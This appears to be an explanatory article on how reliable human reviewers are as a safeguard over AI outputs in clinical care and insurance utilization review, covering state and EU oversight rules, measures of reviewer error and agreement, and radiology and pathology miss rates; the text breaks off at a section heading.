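# Human error in clinical review and the limits of a human in the loop as a safeguard

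## What clinical review is and what a human in the loop is meant to do

In clinical review, a person examines a patient's case, or a conclusion that someone else or a machine has reached about it, to confirm or change a medical or coverage decision. Examples include a radiologist rereading a mammogram that a colleague has already read, and a physician at an insurance company deciding whether a patient's back pain justifies a scan. As hospitals and insurers have adopted artificial intelligence (AI), reviewers have also begun checking its output. In the usual arrangement, called human in the loop, the output takes effect only after a person has approved or changed it.

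The arrangement appeals to lawmakers because it leaves the technology in use while a licensed person remains answerable for the result. The public seems to like it too. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, a November 2026 bulletin from the US health policy research organization KFF, cites polling in which more adults accept AI in health care if a human conducts the final review. Whether the arrangement protects patients depends on how reliably the reviewer finds wrong outputs.

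### The two settings

In diagnosis and treatment, the reviewer checks a reading or a plan, such as a radiologist's report on a scan, a pathologist's account of a tissue slide or a proposed course of drugs. Increasingly, a program produces the reading or plan. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to AI reviewers. In its account, the clinician accepts, rejects or revises a flag for lung cancer, a warning of sepsis or a draft message to a patient, and so becomes the "final filter". Doctors also ask such programs for advice. According to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), surveys indicate that roughly half of US physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool for clinical support.

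*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that helps find acute bleeding on head CT scans. The program highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the flags and the images and decides, under time pressure, whether to intervene. Errors in either direction do harm, since a missed bleed goes untreated and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

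Insurers carry out a form of clinical review called utilization review, in which they decide whether to pay for a service that a clinician has recommended or given. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) distinguishes prior authorization, which happens before the service, from concurrent review during care and retrospective review afterwards. The insurer usually has to decide whether the service is medically necessary for the patient, given the patient's history. Some refusals don't depend on medical necessity, such as when the policy excludes the service altogether, and most state laws on AI in coverage decisions do not necessarily apply to them.

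The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) sets out in unusual detail how a health plan must handle a request for coverage, such as a physician's request for an MRI of the spine. The plan may ask the physician only for information it reasonably needs, and it must judge the request by written criteria consistent with clinical principles. Plan staff or contractors may approve the request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or change it on grounds of medical necessity. The plan must decide within five business days of receiving the necessary information, or within 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If it cannot meet the deadline because it wants an expert reviewer or a further test, it must tell both physician and patient in writing and give an expected decision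 date.

The physician is told of the decision within 24 hours of its being made. If it is a refusal, the patient receives written notice within two business days, with the clinical reasons, the criteria used and instructions for filing a grievance. The physician's copy must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision.

A patient who contests a refusal first appeals to the plan itself. People with private coverage can then take the denial to external review by a body independent of the plan. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people enrolled in the federal Medicare programme, has more levels of appeal. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the plan's own reconsideration, an independent review entity, a hearing before an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and the courts. Each level is another check on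 the first reviewer, but only for people who appeal. For most patients the first review is the only one, because, as *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) notes, patients and providers appeal only a small fraction of denials.

### Where the machine stands

A program can draft, summarize, recommend, sort or decide, and its role determines how much of the case the reviewer still sees. Drafting is the mildest role. When software writes the note of a doctor's visit or an insurer's letter to a patient, a careful reader can compare the text with the facts. A recommendation, such as the haemorrhage score or a finding that a request does not meet the criteria, leaves the evidence available but puts a conclusion next to it. A reviewer who reads only the summary of a long file cannot tell what it left out, and Mello and colleagues worry that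 summaries can also suggest a "right" answer before the reviewer has opened the record.

Software sorts requests for coverage before a clinician reviews them. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer said AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and that Cigna and Aetna say they never use it to deny care. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has an interest in the dispute, calls such statements technically true. She says the software approves straightforward requests by itself and routes the others to a clinician, so that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". She adds that experts' time has shifted from spot-checking random samples of automatic approvals to reviewing the routed cases. If that is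 right, the physician reviews requests that the software has already marked as doubtful, while those it approved get little human attention.

An automatic approval is a decision, though a patient is unlikely to contest it. It is hard to say how common any of these roles is. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, 84% of 93 responding companies in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Mello and colleagues give narrower figures from the same survey: 37% for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management broadly defined. Because these are shares of companies, we cannot tell from them what share of decisions passed through a program, or how much the program contributed to each. The federal government has begun its own trial, the WISeR Model, in which AI companies handle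 prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare in six states.

### Approving and monitoring

People often use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that involves a person. In the strict sense, it means that nothing happens until the person has acted. Gaube and colleagues use the broader idea of human oversight, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when necessary. Their real-time layer includes a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a particular patient. In their systemic layer, people use data from many cases over days or weeks to check for a decline in the program's accuracy or unequal treatment of different groups, and respond by retraining the program or redesigning the work around it.

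In Utah, the same people will move from approving an AI system's prescription refills to monitoring them. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three trials that the state announced in October 2026. In one of them, a system from the company August AI authorizes refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults, excluding controlled drugs. At first, a licensed prescriber reviews each refill before it reaches the patient. In later phases, the prescriber reviews it only afterwards. Even if the prescriber is equally skilled at both stages, only the earlier review can stop a wrong refill from reaching the patient. By the time of the later review, the patient may already have taken the drug, so an objection mainly helps the next patient.

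Monitoring can catch a program that is slightly too strict with one group of patients, even when its decision in each file looks reasonable. But most US coverage rules are meant to protect the individual patient, which requires someone who can stop an error in that patient's case.

### The rules that rest on human review

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations*, if a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse all or part of a request as not medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer must have relevant expertise and a current, unrestricted licence. According to KFF's summary, regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 add that plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. The rules for private plans in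 Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny, and do not mention AI.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. Under it, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that determination and must consider the requesting physician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on group data, regulators may inspect it, and the plan must periodically review its performance. The statute does not settle whether sorting requests counts as delay, though a program that could have approved the MRI at once and instead sends it to a queue has arguably delayed it.

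Other states followed. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four that passed laws in 2025 against the use of AI to deny care, including Arizona and Maryland. According to the American Medical Association, earlier drafts of the Arizona law dealt with AI, but the enacted law requires the plan's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, with independent medical judgement and without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. This would cover a nurse's recommendation as well as a program's.

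KFF's latest count, in April 2026, was nine state laws specifically on AI in coverage determinations. Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists the states: Washington, California, Utah, Nebraska, Texas, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland and Alabama. Arizona is absent, perhaps because the final text of its law left out AI. KFF's November bulletin reports a tally by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, which had found by mid-October that eight states enacted limits during 2026 on insurers relying solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. The two numbers can't be added together because Alabama's law, for example, is in KFF's nine and also appears among the year's new laws in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

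The laws differ in how much they require of the reviewer. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to make an adverse determination on medical necessity. Alabama's law, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars decisions by AI alone and requires insurers to disclose their use of AI. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, expressly authorizes insurers to automate tasks with AI. SB 444 is part of a set of laws that limit the use of AI in coverage determinations.

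State law also doesn't protect many patients, because most workers with insurance through an employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. These plans owe their members a "full and fair" review, but according to KFF, no federal guidance has yet explained what that means when a review involves an AI tool. In 2025, many insurers voluntarily pledged to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization.

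Rules for patient care are newer. According to KFF's November bulletin, a 2026 California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. The description resembles a bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1979* (2026). The bill's April version barred clinical decisions based solely on a decision support system's output and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement in approving any decision based on that output.

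Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gaube and colleagues summarize it as requiring people to oversee these systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. These people must be able to understand, override and stop the system, which is closer to monitoring than to approving every case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since 2018, gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still demand human intervention.

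AI developers set similar terms for their customers. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review advice and decisions about health care and insurance coverage before they reached consumers. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred automating high-stakes medical and insurance decisions without human review.

### The inference and its four conditions

These rules all assume that the machine will sometimes be wrong, but that a qualified person can recognize a wrong answer and will see it in time to keep it from harming the patient. AHRQ points out that this approach relies on clinicians reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Some critics go further and argue that badly designed review gives only an illusion of control.

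The legal texts mostly specify who the reviewer is and what the reviewer must consider. California requires a plan to review its software's accuracy, but the same section sets no accuracy standard for the physician who signs the refusal. A plan can therefore comply even if its physician considers every file and catches only one in ten of the software's mistakes.

For the inference to hold, four conditions must hold together, and the rest of the text tests them against the evidence.

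A reviewer can catch a program's error only if they could have found it unaided. If a radiologist reading the CT images alone would have missed a bleed, having that radiologist review the output of a program that also missed it adds no protection for that patient. A licence is a rough indicator of this ability, and phrases such as "clinical peer" are meant to specify it more closely.

The reviewer is still meant to judge independently after seeing the machine's output. But a radiologist who would have found a bleed without the program's help may look less carefully when it flags nothing. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of examining the evidence oneself. Arizona's legislation and AB 1979 both call for independent judgement, apparently for this reason, but a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer exercised it.

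A human reviewer is meant to have the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the software. California's deadline of five business days limits how long the patient waits, but it doesn't set how long the physician must spend on the file. According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer's capacity to intervene depends on understanding that action is needed and having enough control to take it. An insurer's physician who fears trouble for departing from the software's recommendation may understand that action is needed but lack the control to take it.

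A reviewer is meant to correct the errors they find without introducing new ones. A reviewer who correctly distrusts the program's reading still has to supply a better one, and one who distrusts it too readily will overrule correct readings. The correction also has to come in time to help. Gaube and colleagues reserve "synergy" for the demanding case in which people intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

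A review corrects a wrong output only if all four conditions hold, so the shortfalls multiply. Suppose the first condition holds for 90% of wrong outputs, and each later condition holds for 90% of the cases that met the earlier ones. The review then corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the machine's errors, and about a third still reach patients. These figures are hypothetical, and they leave out any correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

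## What counts as a reviewer's error and how it is measured

A reviewer makes an error when their decision departs from the reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer. Suppose two physicians at an insurance company read the same request for an MRI of the spine, and one approves it while the other denies it. A month later the first physician receives the file again, doesn't recognize it and denies it. The physicians disagreed with each other, and the first was also inconsistent, but we need a reference standard to judge whether the patient should have had the scan.

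Researchers measure disagreement by giving the same cases to several reviewers under identical conditions, and inconsistency by giving the same cases to one reviewer more than once. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had pathologists from eight US states interpret 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. Pathologists who reread biopsies in this way repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with atypia (abnormal-looking cells), according to figures quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. Such figures can be calculated without knowing the correct diagnosis.

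The two measures overlap because a reviewer who judges the same case differently at different times will also differ from colleagues. When two physicians disagree once, we can't tell whether they hold different standards or whether either would have answered differently on another day.

### Bias and noise

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, uses a shooting range to illustrate two components of error. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, which is bias. Another team's shots scatter widely around it, which is noise. Someone who looks only at the back of the target can see the scatter but not where the bull's-eye is. In the same way, an organization can measure how much its reviewers' judgements vary without knowing which of them are right. It can't detect bias that way, because judgements that agree closely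 can all be wrong in the same direction.

Organizations can measure noise by giving identical cases to many employees and comparing the answers, a procedure called a noise audit. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes one at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters setting the payout on the same claim. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgement, 828 senior executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%. The percentages express the gap between two judgements as a share of their average. In an example from a blog post by Collins, prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200, about two-thirds of their $300 average. The underwriters and adjusters were setting amounts of money, so the figures don't measure how often two physicians would disagree on whether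 a scan is necessary.

For amounts, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, with noise measured as a standard deviation. If adjusters underpay by $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $200, their average squared error is 10,000 + 40,000 = 50,000. Removing the bias would cut this by a fifth, while halving the noise would cut it by three-fifths.

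In yes-or-no decisions, a biased reviewer denies too many requests or too few. A noisy group of reviewers can deny the right number of requests but deny the wrong ones. An insurer that monitors only its physicians' denial rates would miss those errors.

Kahneman defines bias as the average error in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, but UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021) uses the word more loosely, for the effect of outside information on one judgement. A fingerprint analyst who sees only the print and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another shows noise, while one who changes the answer after hearing that ballistics evidence points elsewhere shows bias. Automation bias is a bias in this looser sense, and it may not change the average error. For example, a program's advice could sway a physician towards approval in some files and denial in others,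 with the effects cancelling out on average.

### When disagreement proves a mistake

Olivier Sibony, Kahneman's co-author, told McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. That follows if there is a single right answer. For example, if one radiologist reports a bleed on a CT scan and another reports none, exactly one of them is wrong.

Disagreement between reviewers gives a minimum for their error rate. If two reviewers disagree on 12 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they have made at least 12 errors between them, an average of at least 6% each. There may be more errors in the cases on which they agree, because both can be wrong together. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who reverses 12 of their own 100 decisions on a second reading, because one of the two answers was wrong each time.

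The inference fails where the categories are blurred. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of plasma cells, which pathologists count in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires at least 10% clonal plasma cells, but the cells range continuously in appearance from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that the profession has never fully written down. Specialists quoted in CLP's *Study examines diagnostic accuracy pathologists interpreting breast biopsies* describe a similar continuum in breast tissue, from normal to invasive cancer, which doctors must divide into categories to choose a treatment. Some of the low self-agreement on atypia may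 therefore come from the categories rather than from careless reading.

Gitau's argument covers only cells near the boundary, so it doesn't excuse a pathologist who overlooks a marrow full of unmistakable plasma cells. Variation near the boundary still matters to patients, since one may start chemotherapy and another go home depending on who looked at the slide. We can fairly call that arbitrary, but to call it an error we would have to say which patient got the wrong answer.

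### Where the right answer comes from

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that no single error-free test exists for most conditions. Researchers therefore have to use an imperfect standard, usually what happened to the patient later or the opinion of an expert panel. In insurance, a written coverage rule can also be the standard.

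A reviewer's judgement can be checked against what later happens to the patient. For example, a radiologist calls a mammogram normal, and a year later the patient has breast cancer. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on another reader's opinion of the same image. But the tumour may have grown after the scan, and in other cases treatment prevents the outcome that would have shown a warning was right.

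Follow-up is also uneven. *Symptom checkers* (2026) examines the evidence on programs that tell people how urgently they need care. Of nine studies that used real patients and covered a broad range of complaints, seven recruited from healthcare facilities and took the correct diagnosis from patient records. None of the studies it surveyed followed up everyone the program had classed as low priority, or even a random sample of them. Such studies are most likely to miss people who were wrongly told they could wait. Coverage decisions have the same gap, because if an insurer refuses a scan and the patient never has it, nobody learns what it would have shown.

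**Expert panel.** Panels can combine many pieces of information about a patient, but most are small. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviewed 318 studies that used one. The median panel had three members, and a quarter had two or fewer. In 31% of the studies, the test being evaluated was a software tool such as AI. The accuracy reported for a program in such a study is often its agreement with about three people. Accuracy in studies of clinicians can also mean agreement with a small panel. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 75.3% of readings matched the reference diagnosis, which was made by three pathologists.

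A panel's mistakes can make a reviewer's error rate look too high or too low. If the panel is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who is always right will appear to err in 5%, while one who makes exactly the panel's mistakes will appear perfect. Settling split votes by majority also hides how uncertain the case was, so Gitau favours recording the spread of opinion.

A panel should reach its own conclusion before seeing the one it is meant to check. Experts who see a program's conclusion first may follow it, and the program will then look more accurate than it is. Researchers call this incorporation bias. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the middle ear, withheld almost all the results under test from its six experts. It divided the experts into two panels and gave 20 of the patients to both, to see whether they would reach the same diagnosis.

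Judging whether care was appropriate is harder for a panel than judging whether a disease was present. In *Appropriateness of Care*, published by the research organization RAND, eight physicians rated the appropriateness of 45 possible reasons for endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery. They also estimated the chance of outcomes such as a stroke with and without the surgery, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate when the operation was worthwhile. The physicians' ratings had a significant positive correlation with these calculations for only two of the eight. The other six physicians' ratings were not a reliable guide to the benefit they themselves expected.

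A written coverage rule makes a reviewer's decisions easy to score. Suppose an insurer's criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy before an MRI of the spine, and a physician denies a request after four. The denial is correct under the rule, but it may still have been wrong for the patient if they couldn't attend physiotherapy or had symptoms that the rule's writers did not foresee. Medicare Advantage rules require plans to consider such circumstances, so a reviewer who applies the criteria mechanically can make a decision that meets the criteria but violates the Medicare rules. Appeals provide a second opinion, but overturn rates are a misleading measure of error because the patients who appeal are a small and unrepresentative group.

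Whether a denial counts as an error can therefore depend on the standard used. If the patient with back pain turns out to have a spinal tumour, the physician's denial is wrong judged by the outcome but correct under the six-week rule. A panel would have to judge the denial by what the file showed at the time, which panels find difficult once they know about the tumour.

### How a bad outcome changes the verdict

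Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the severity of a patient's injury affects how reviewers judge the care. They took 21 cases, covering eight classes of anaesthetic complication, in which patients had suffered either temporary or permanent injuries. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, replacing a temporary one with a plausible permanent one or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and assigned them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists who did not know the purpose of the study. These reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable practice.

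Reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was worse. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. Because the care was identical within each pair, Caplan and colleagues could detect the bias without deciding whether any of the care had been appropriate.

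Baron and Hershey (1988) found that subjects rated the thinking behind medical decisions and monetary gambles as better when things turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Those whom the researchers asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but had let them count anyway. These results weaken the defence that a harsher rating is reasonable because a permanent injury may hint at a mistake nobody wrote down.

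The 1991 experiment covered one specialty, and its reviewers relied on written case summaries and their own judgement. Their ratings might have shifted less if they had used explicit criteria. Still, a gap of about 30 points on identical care is large enough to undermine any count of "substandard" decisions when the reviewers knew the patient's outcome.

PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website, notes that radiologists who know a patient's outcome read chest X-rays differently from those who don't. It recommends hiding the outcome and having an independent panel assess the process of care in a structured way. Outcomes can still serve as a reference standard, since a later scan can help establish that a bleed was present and the radiologist missed it. The panel should then judge from the original images alone whether a careful radiologist would have seen it. The precaution matters when a hospital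 compares clinicians with software. If it judges the clinicians by cases that ended badly and the software on an ordinary test set, the clinicians will look worse for reasons unrelated to skill.

### Agreement beyond chance

Reviewers who share a bias may agree very well. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed on the appropriateness of care more than chance would explain (P < 0.0001). The P value doesn't show how strong the agreement was or whether the reviewers were right.

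The usual measure of strength is kappa, which corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. Take 100 hypothetical requests for coverage:

| | Reviewer B denies | Reviewer B approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A denies | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewer A approves | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 requests, or 88%. But each denies only 10%, and two people who denied 10% of requests at random would often agree simply because both approve nearly everything. Both would deny 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of requests and both would approve 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that it could have been:

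kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.33 is "fair" under a common set of labels, which *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* reproduces but calls arbitrary. The raw counts are more informative here. Of the 16 requests that at least one reviewer denied, both denied only four. The reviewers have the same denial rate, so neither is stricter overall, yet each approved 60% of the requests the other denied.

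The same pattern occurs in real studies. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), two pathologists assessed 146 images from a new kind of microscope during breast cancer surgery. Their agreement on whether a tumour was present was 97.3%, with a kappa of 0.942. Their agreement on whether an image contained artefacts was 84.2%, but kappa was only 0.355.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows that kappa can fall close to 0 despite 85% agreement when the patients are very similar. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's kappa, used above, calculates it from each reviewer's own denial rate. Another version assumes that each reviewer tosses a fair coin, so that chance agreement is 50%, and gives 0.76 for the same table. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without its definition and the underlying counts.

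Vanbelle and colleagues also work through a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. On average, any two of them agree on 73% of the recordings. Four of the obstetricians call between 30% and 45% abnormal, while the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Without the fifth, average agreement rises to 88%. But the fifth could be right and the other four could be missing babies in distress, so these figures alone don't justify retraining the fifth. The estimate of agreement is also imprecise because the sample is small. Cohen's version of kappa for all five is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67.

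### What one reviewer does to total error

To judge a human in the loop, we need two error rates. The miss rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. To measure these rates, researchers need a reference standard and must count wrong and right outputs separately.

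Call the machine's error rate e, the reviewer's miss rate m and the false alarm rate f. After review, a case is wrong either because the machine erred and the reviewer missed it, or because the machine was right and the reviewer spoiled it:

error after review = e × m + (1 − e) × f

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and that the reviewer misses 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. The machine's error remains in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of cases, and the reviewer introduces a new error in 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85%. Total error falls from 5% to 4.85%.

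In 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 300 of the machine's 500 errors and introduces 285 of their own. A hospital that counted overrides as a sign of vigilance would record 585, almost half of which were mistakes.

The reviewer reduces total error only if the errors removed, e × (1 − m), exceed the errors added, (1 − e) × f. With these rates, the reviewer makes the results worse when the machine's error rate is below about 4.8%.

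| Machine's error rate | Machine errors that remain | New errors | Total after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.40% | 2.97% | 3.37% |
| 5% | 2.00% | 2.85% | 4.85% |
| 20% | 8.00% | 2.40% | 10.40% |

The table holds the reviewer's rates constant, although people may behave differently when the machine is rarely wrong. It also assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces the right one. That is true when the only options are approval and denial, but a doctor who rejects the wrong drug can still prescribe another wrong drug. If that happened in a tenth of the 300 corrections, total error would be 5.15%, slightly more than with no review.

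Total error also counts every mistake equally, however serious it is. Suppose the machine's errors in the 5% example were all missed bleeds and the reviewer's new errors were all false alarms. In 10,000 scans, review would cut missed bleeds from 500 to 200 but wrongly flag 285 patients. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade, even though total errors would fall only from 500 to 485. In insurance, a physician who checks only proposed denials can correct the software's wrong denials but not its wrong approvals.

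## How often clinicians misread scans, slides and records

To catch a machine's error, a reviewer must be able to find it without help. Studies of clinicians working alone give an idea of how often they could. Radiologists miss about one in eight breast cancers among the women they screen, and pathologists fail to recognize about one in 25 invasive breast cancers on a slide. Physicians reviewing hospital records disagree so often about whether a death was preventable that it is hard to establish an error rate.

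### Mammograms

Mammography has the best figures because tumour registries show what happened to nearly every woman after her scan. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) analysed 2.3 million routine screening examinations of almost 900,000 US women between 2011 and 2018. Some were standard digital mammograms, and others used tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast. The study counted a reading as a miss if the radiologist called the mammogram normal and doctors diagnosed breast cancer within the next 12 months. It counted a reading as a false alarm if the radiologist called the woman back and doctors found no cancer in that time.

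| | Standard digital | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examinations | 1,843,591 | 458,175 |
| Examinations with cancer | 11,212 | 3,018 |
| Cancers missed | 1,390 (12.4%) | 380 (12.6%) |
| False alarms, as a share of examinations without cancer | 179,730 (9.8%) | 35,565 (7.8%) |

Radiologists usually express the same results as sensitivity, the share of cancers found (about 87% here), and specificity, the share of healthy women cleared (90% and 92%).

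If a program had wrongly called all 3,018 cancers in the tomosynthesis column normal, and the radiologists had then read the scans without being influenced by it, they would have corrected 2,638 of its errors and missed 380. The cancers that a real program missed would probably be fainter on average, so the radiologists would miss a larger share of them.

The protection also depends on who reads the scan. Among the 73 radiologists who had read enough tomosynthesis scans to be compared, the middle half had miss rates between about 7% and 17%. The study included 525 radiologists, and Onega and colleagues caution that those who read fewer scans may do worse. The 2011–2018 figures are still the latest estimates in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography*. Many US clinics used an older kind of detection software in those years, and the benchmarks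 don't separate out readings made with it, so the figures include some computer-aided readings.

*The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports sensitivities from 55% to 91% and specificities from 84% to 97% across types of mammography.

Some missed cancers left no visible sign on the scan, so missing them wasn't the reader's error. To find out how many, researchers re-examine the mammograms of women whose cancers were found between screenings. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists re-examined 119 such cases from a Swiss programme and found signs of cancer in 37, or 31%. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for practising radiologists, puts the share visible in retrospect at nearly half.

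If the Swiss share applied to the cancers missed in the US, radiologists would have overlooked visible signs in about 4% of all the cancers, and no human reader could have seen the other 8% or 9% on that scan. This is a rough estimate because the programmes differ. More care or time in human review could help only with the visible cancers.

Even the share of cancers visible on earlier scans is uncertain, because people see more when they know where to look. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a Norwegian review from August 2025 in which three experienced radiologists had the later scans and the confirmed location of each tumour. They separated obvious findings from subtle ones, which would not necessarily have justified calling the woman back. The resulting error rate depends on whether the subtle findings count as errors.

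### X-rays and CT scans

Error rates for other kinds of imaging often look lower, partly because researchers divide the errors by all reports, including those on patients with nothing wrong. Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, checked the original reports on 1,006 X-rays of bones and joints. They counted 67 missed findings, or 6.7% of the X-rays. But only 41% of the X-rays were abnormal, and for those the miss rate was 14%, close to the figure for mammograms. The 14% rate is the relevant one for human review because it estimates how often the reader would fail to correct a program that had wrongly called an X-ray normal.

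Hospitals also produce figures in their routine work, when consultants check the provisional reports written at night by residents, who are doctors still training as specialists. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the reports on 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations, and in 5.6% the difference was serious enough to change the patient's treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reported almost the same result for trainees' reports on 1,250 CT scans, with 14% discrepant and 6% seriously so.

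Both studies treat the consultant as the reference standard, so the consultants' own mistakes could throw the rates off in either direction.

Most serious errors in cancer imaging seem to come from missing an abnormality rather than misjudging what it was. Gormly, Brown and Agarwal, in an abstract in *Proceedings of ICIS SGCR-WIRES 2024*, reviewed 134 CT reports on cancer patients that an Australian radiology practice had logged as discrepant over eight years. In 96% of them, the radiologist had missed something. Many of the overlooked tumours were easy to see afterwards, including 65% of those in lymph nodes. The database can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen, because it contains only reports in which someone noticed a problem.

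According to *Let us talk about mistakes*, the radiologist Garland reported in 1959 that readers of 5,000 chest X-rays disagreed with one another 30% of the time and with their own earlier readings 21% of the time. The 30% figure still circulates, but both figures are rates of disagreement, not error rates for radiology.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis rather than detection in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's diagnostic quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. On a subset of the cases, the radiologists working without AI named the right disease 77.6% of the time. Journals choose quiz cases because they are instructive, so radiologists' accuracy would be higher in ordinary work.

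### Overlooking what is in plain view

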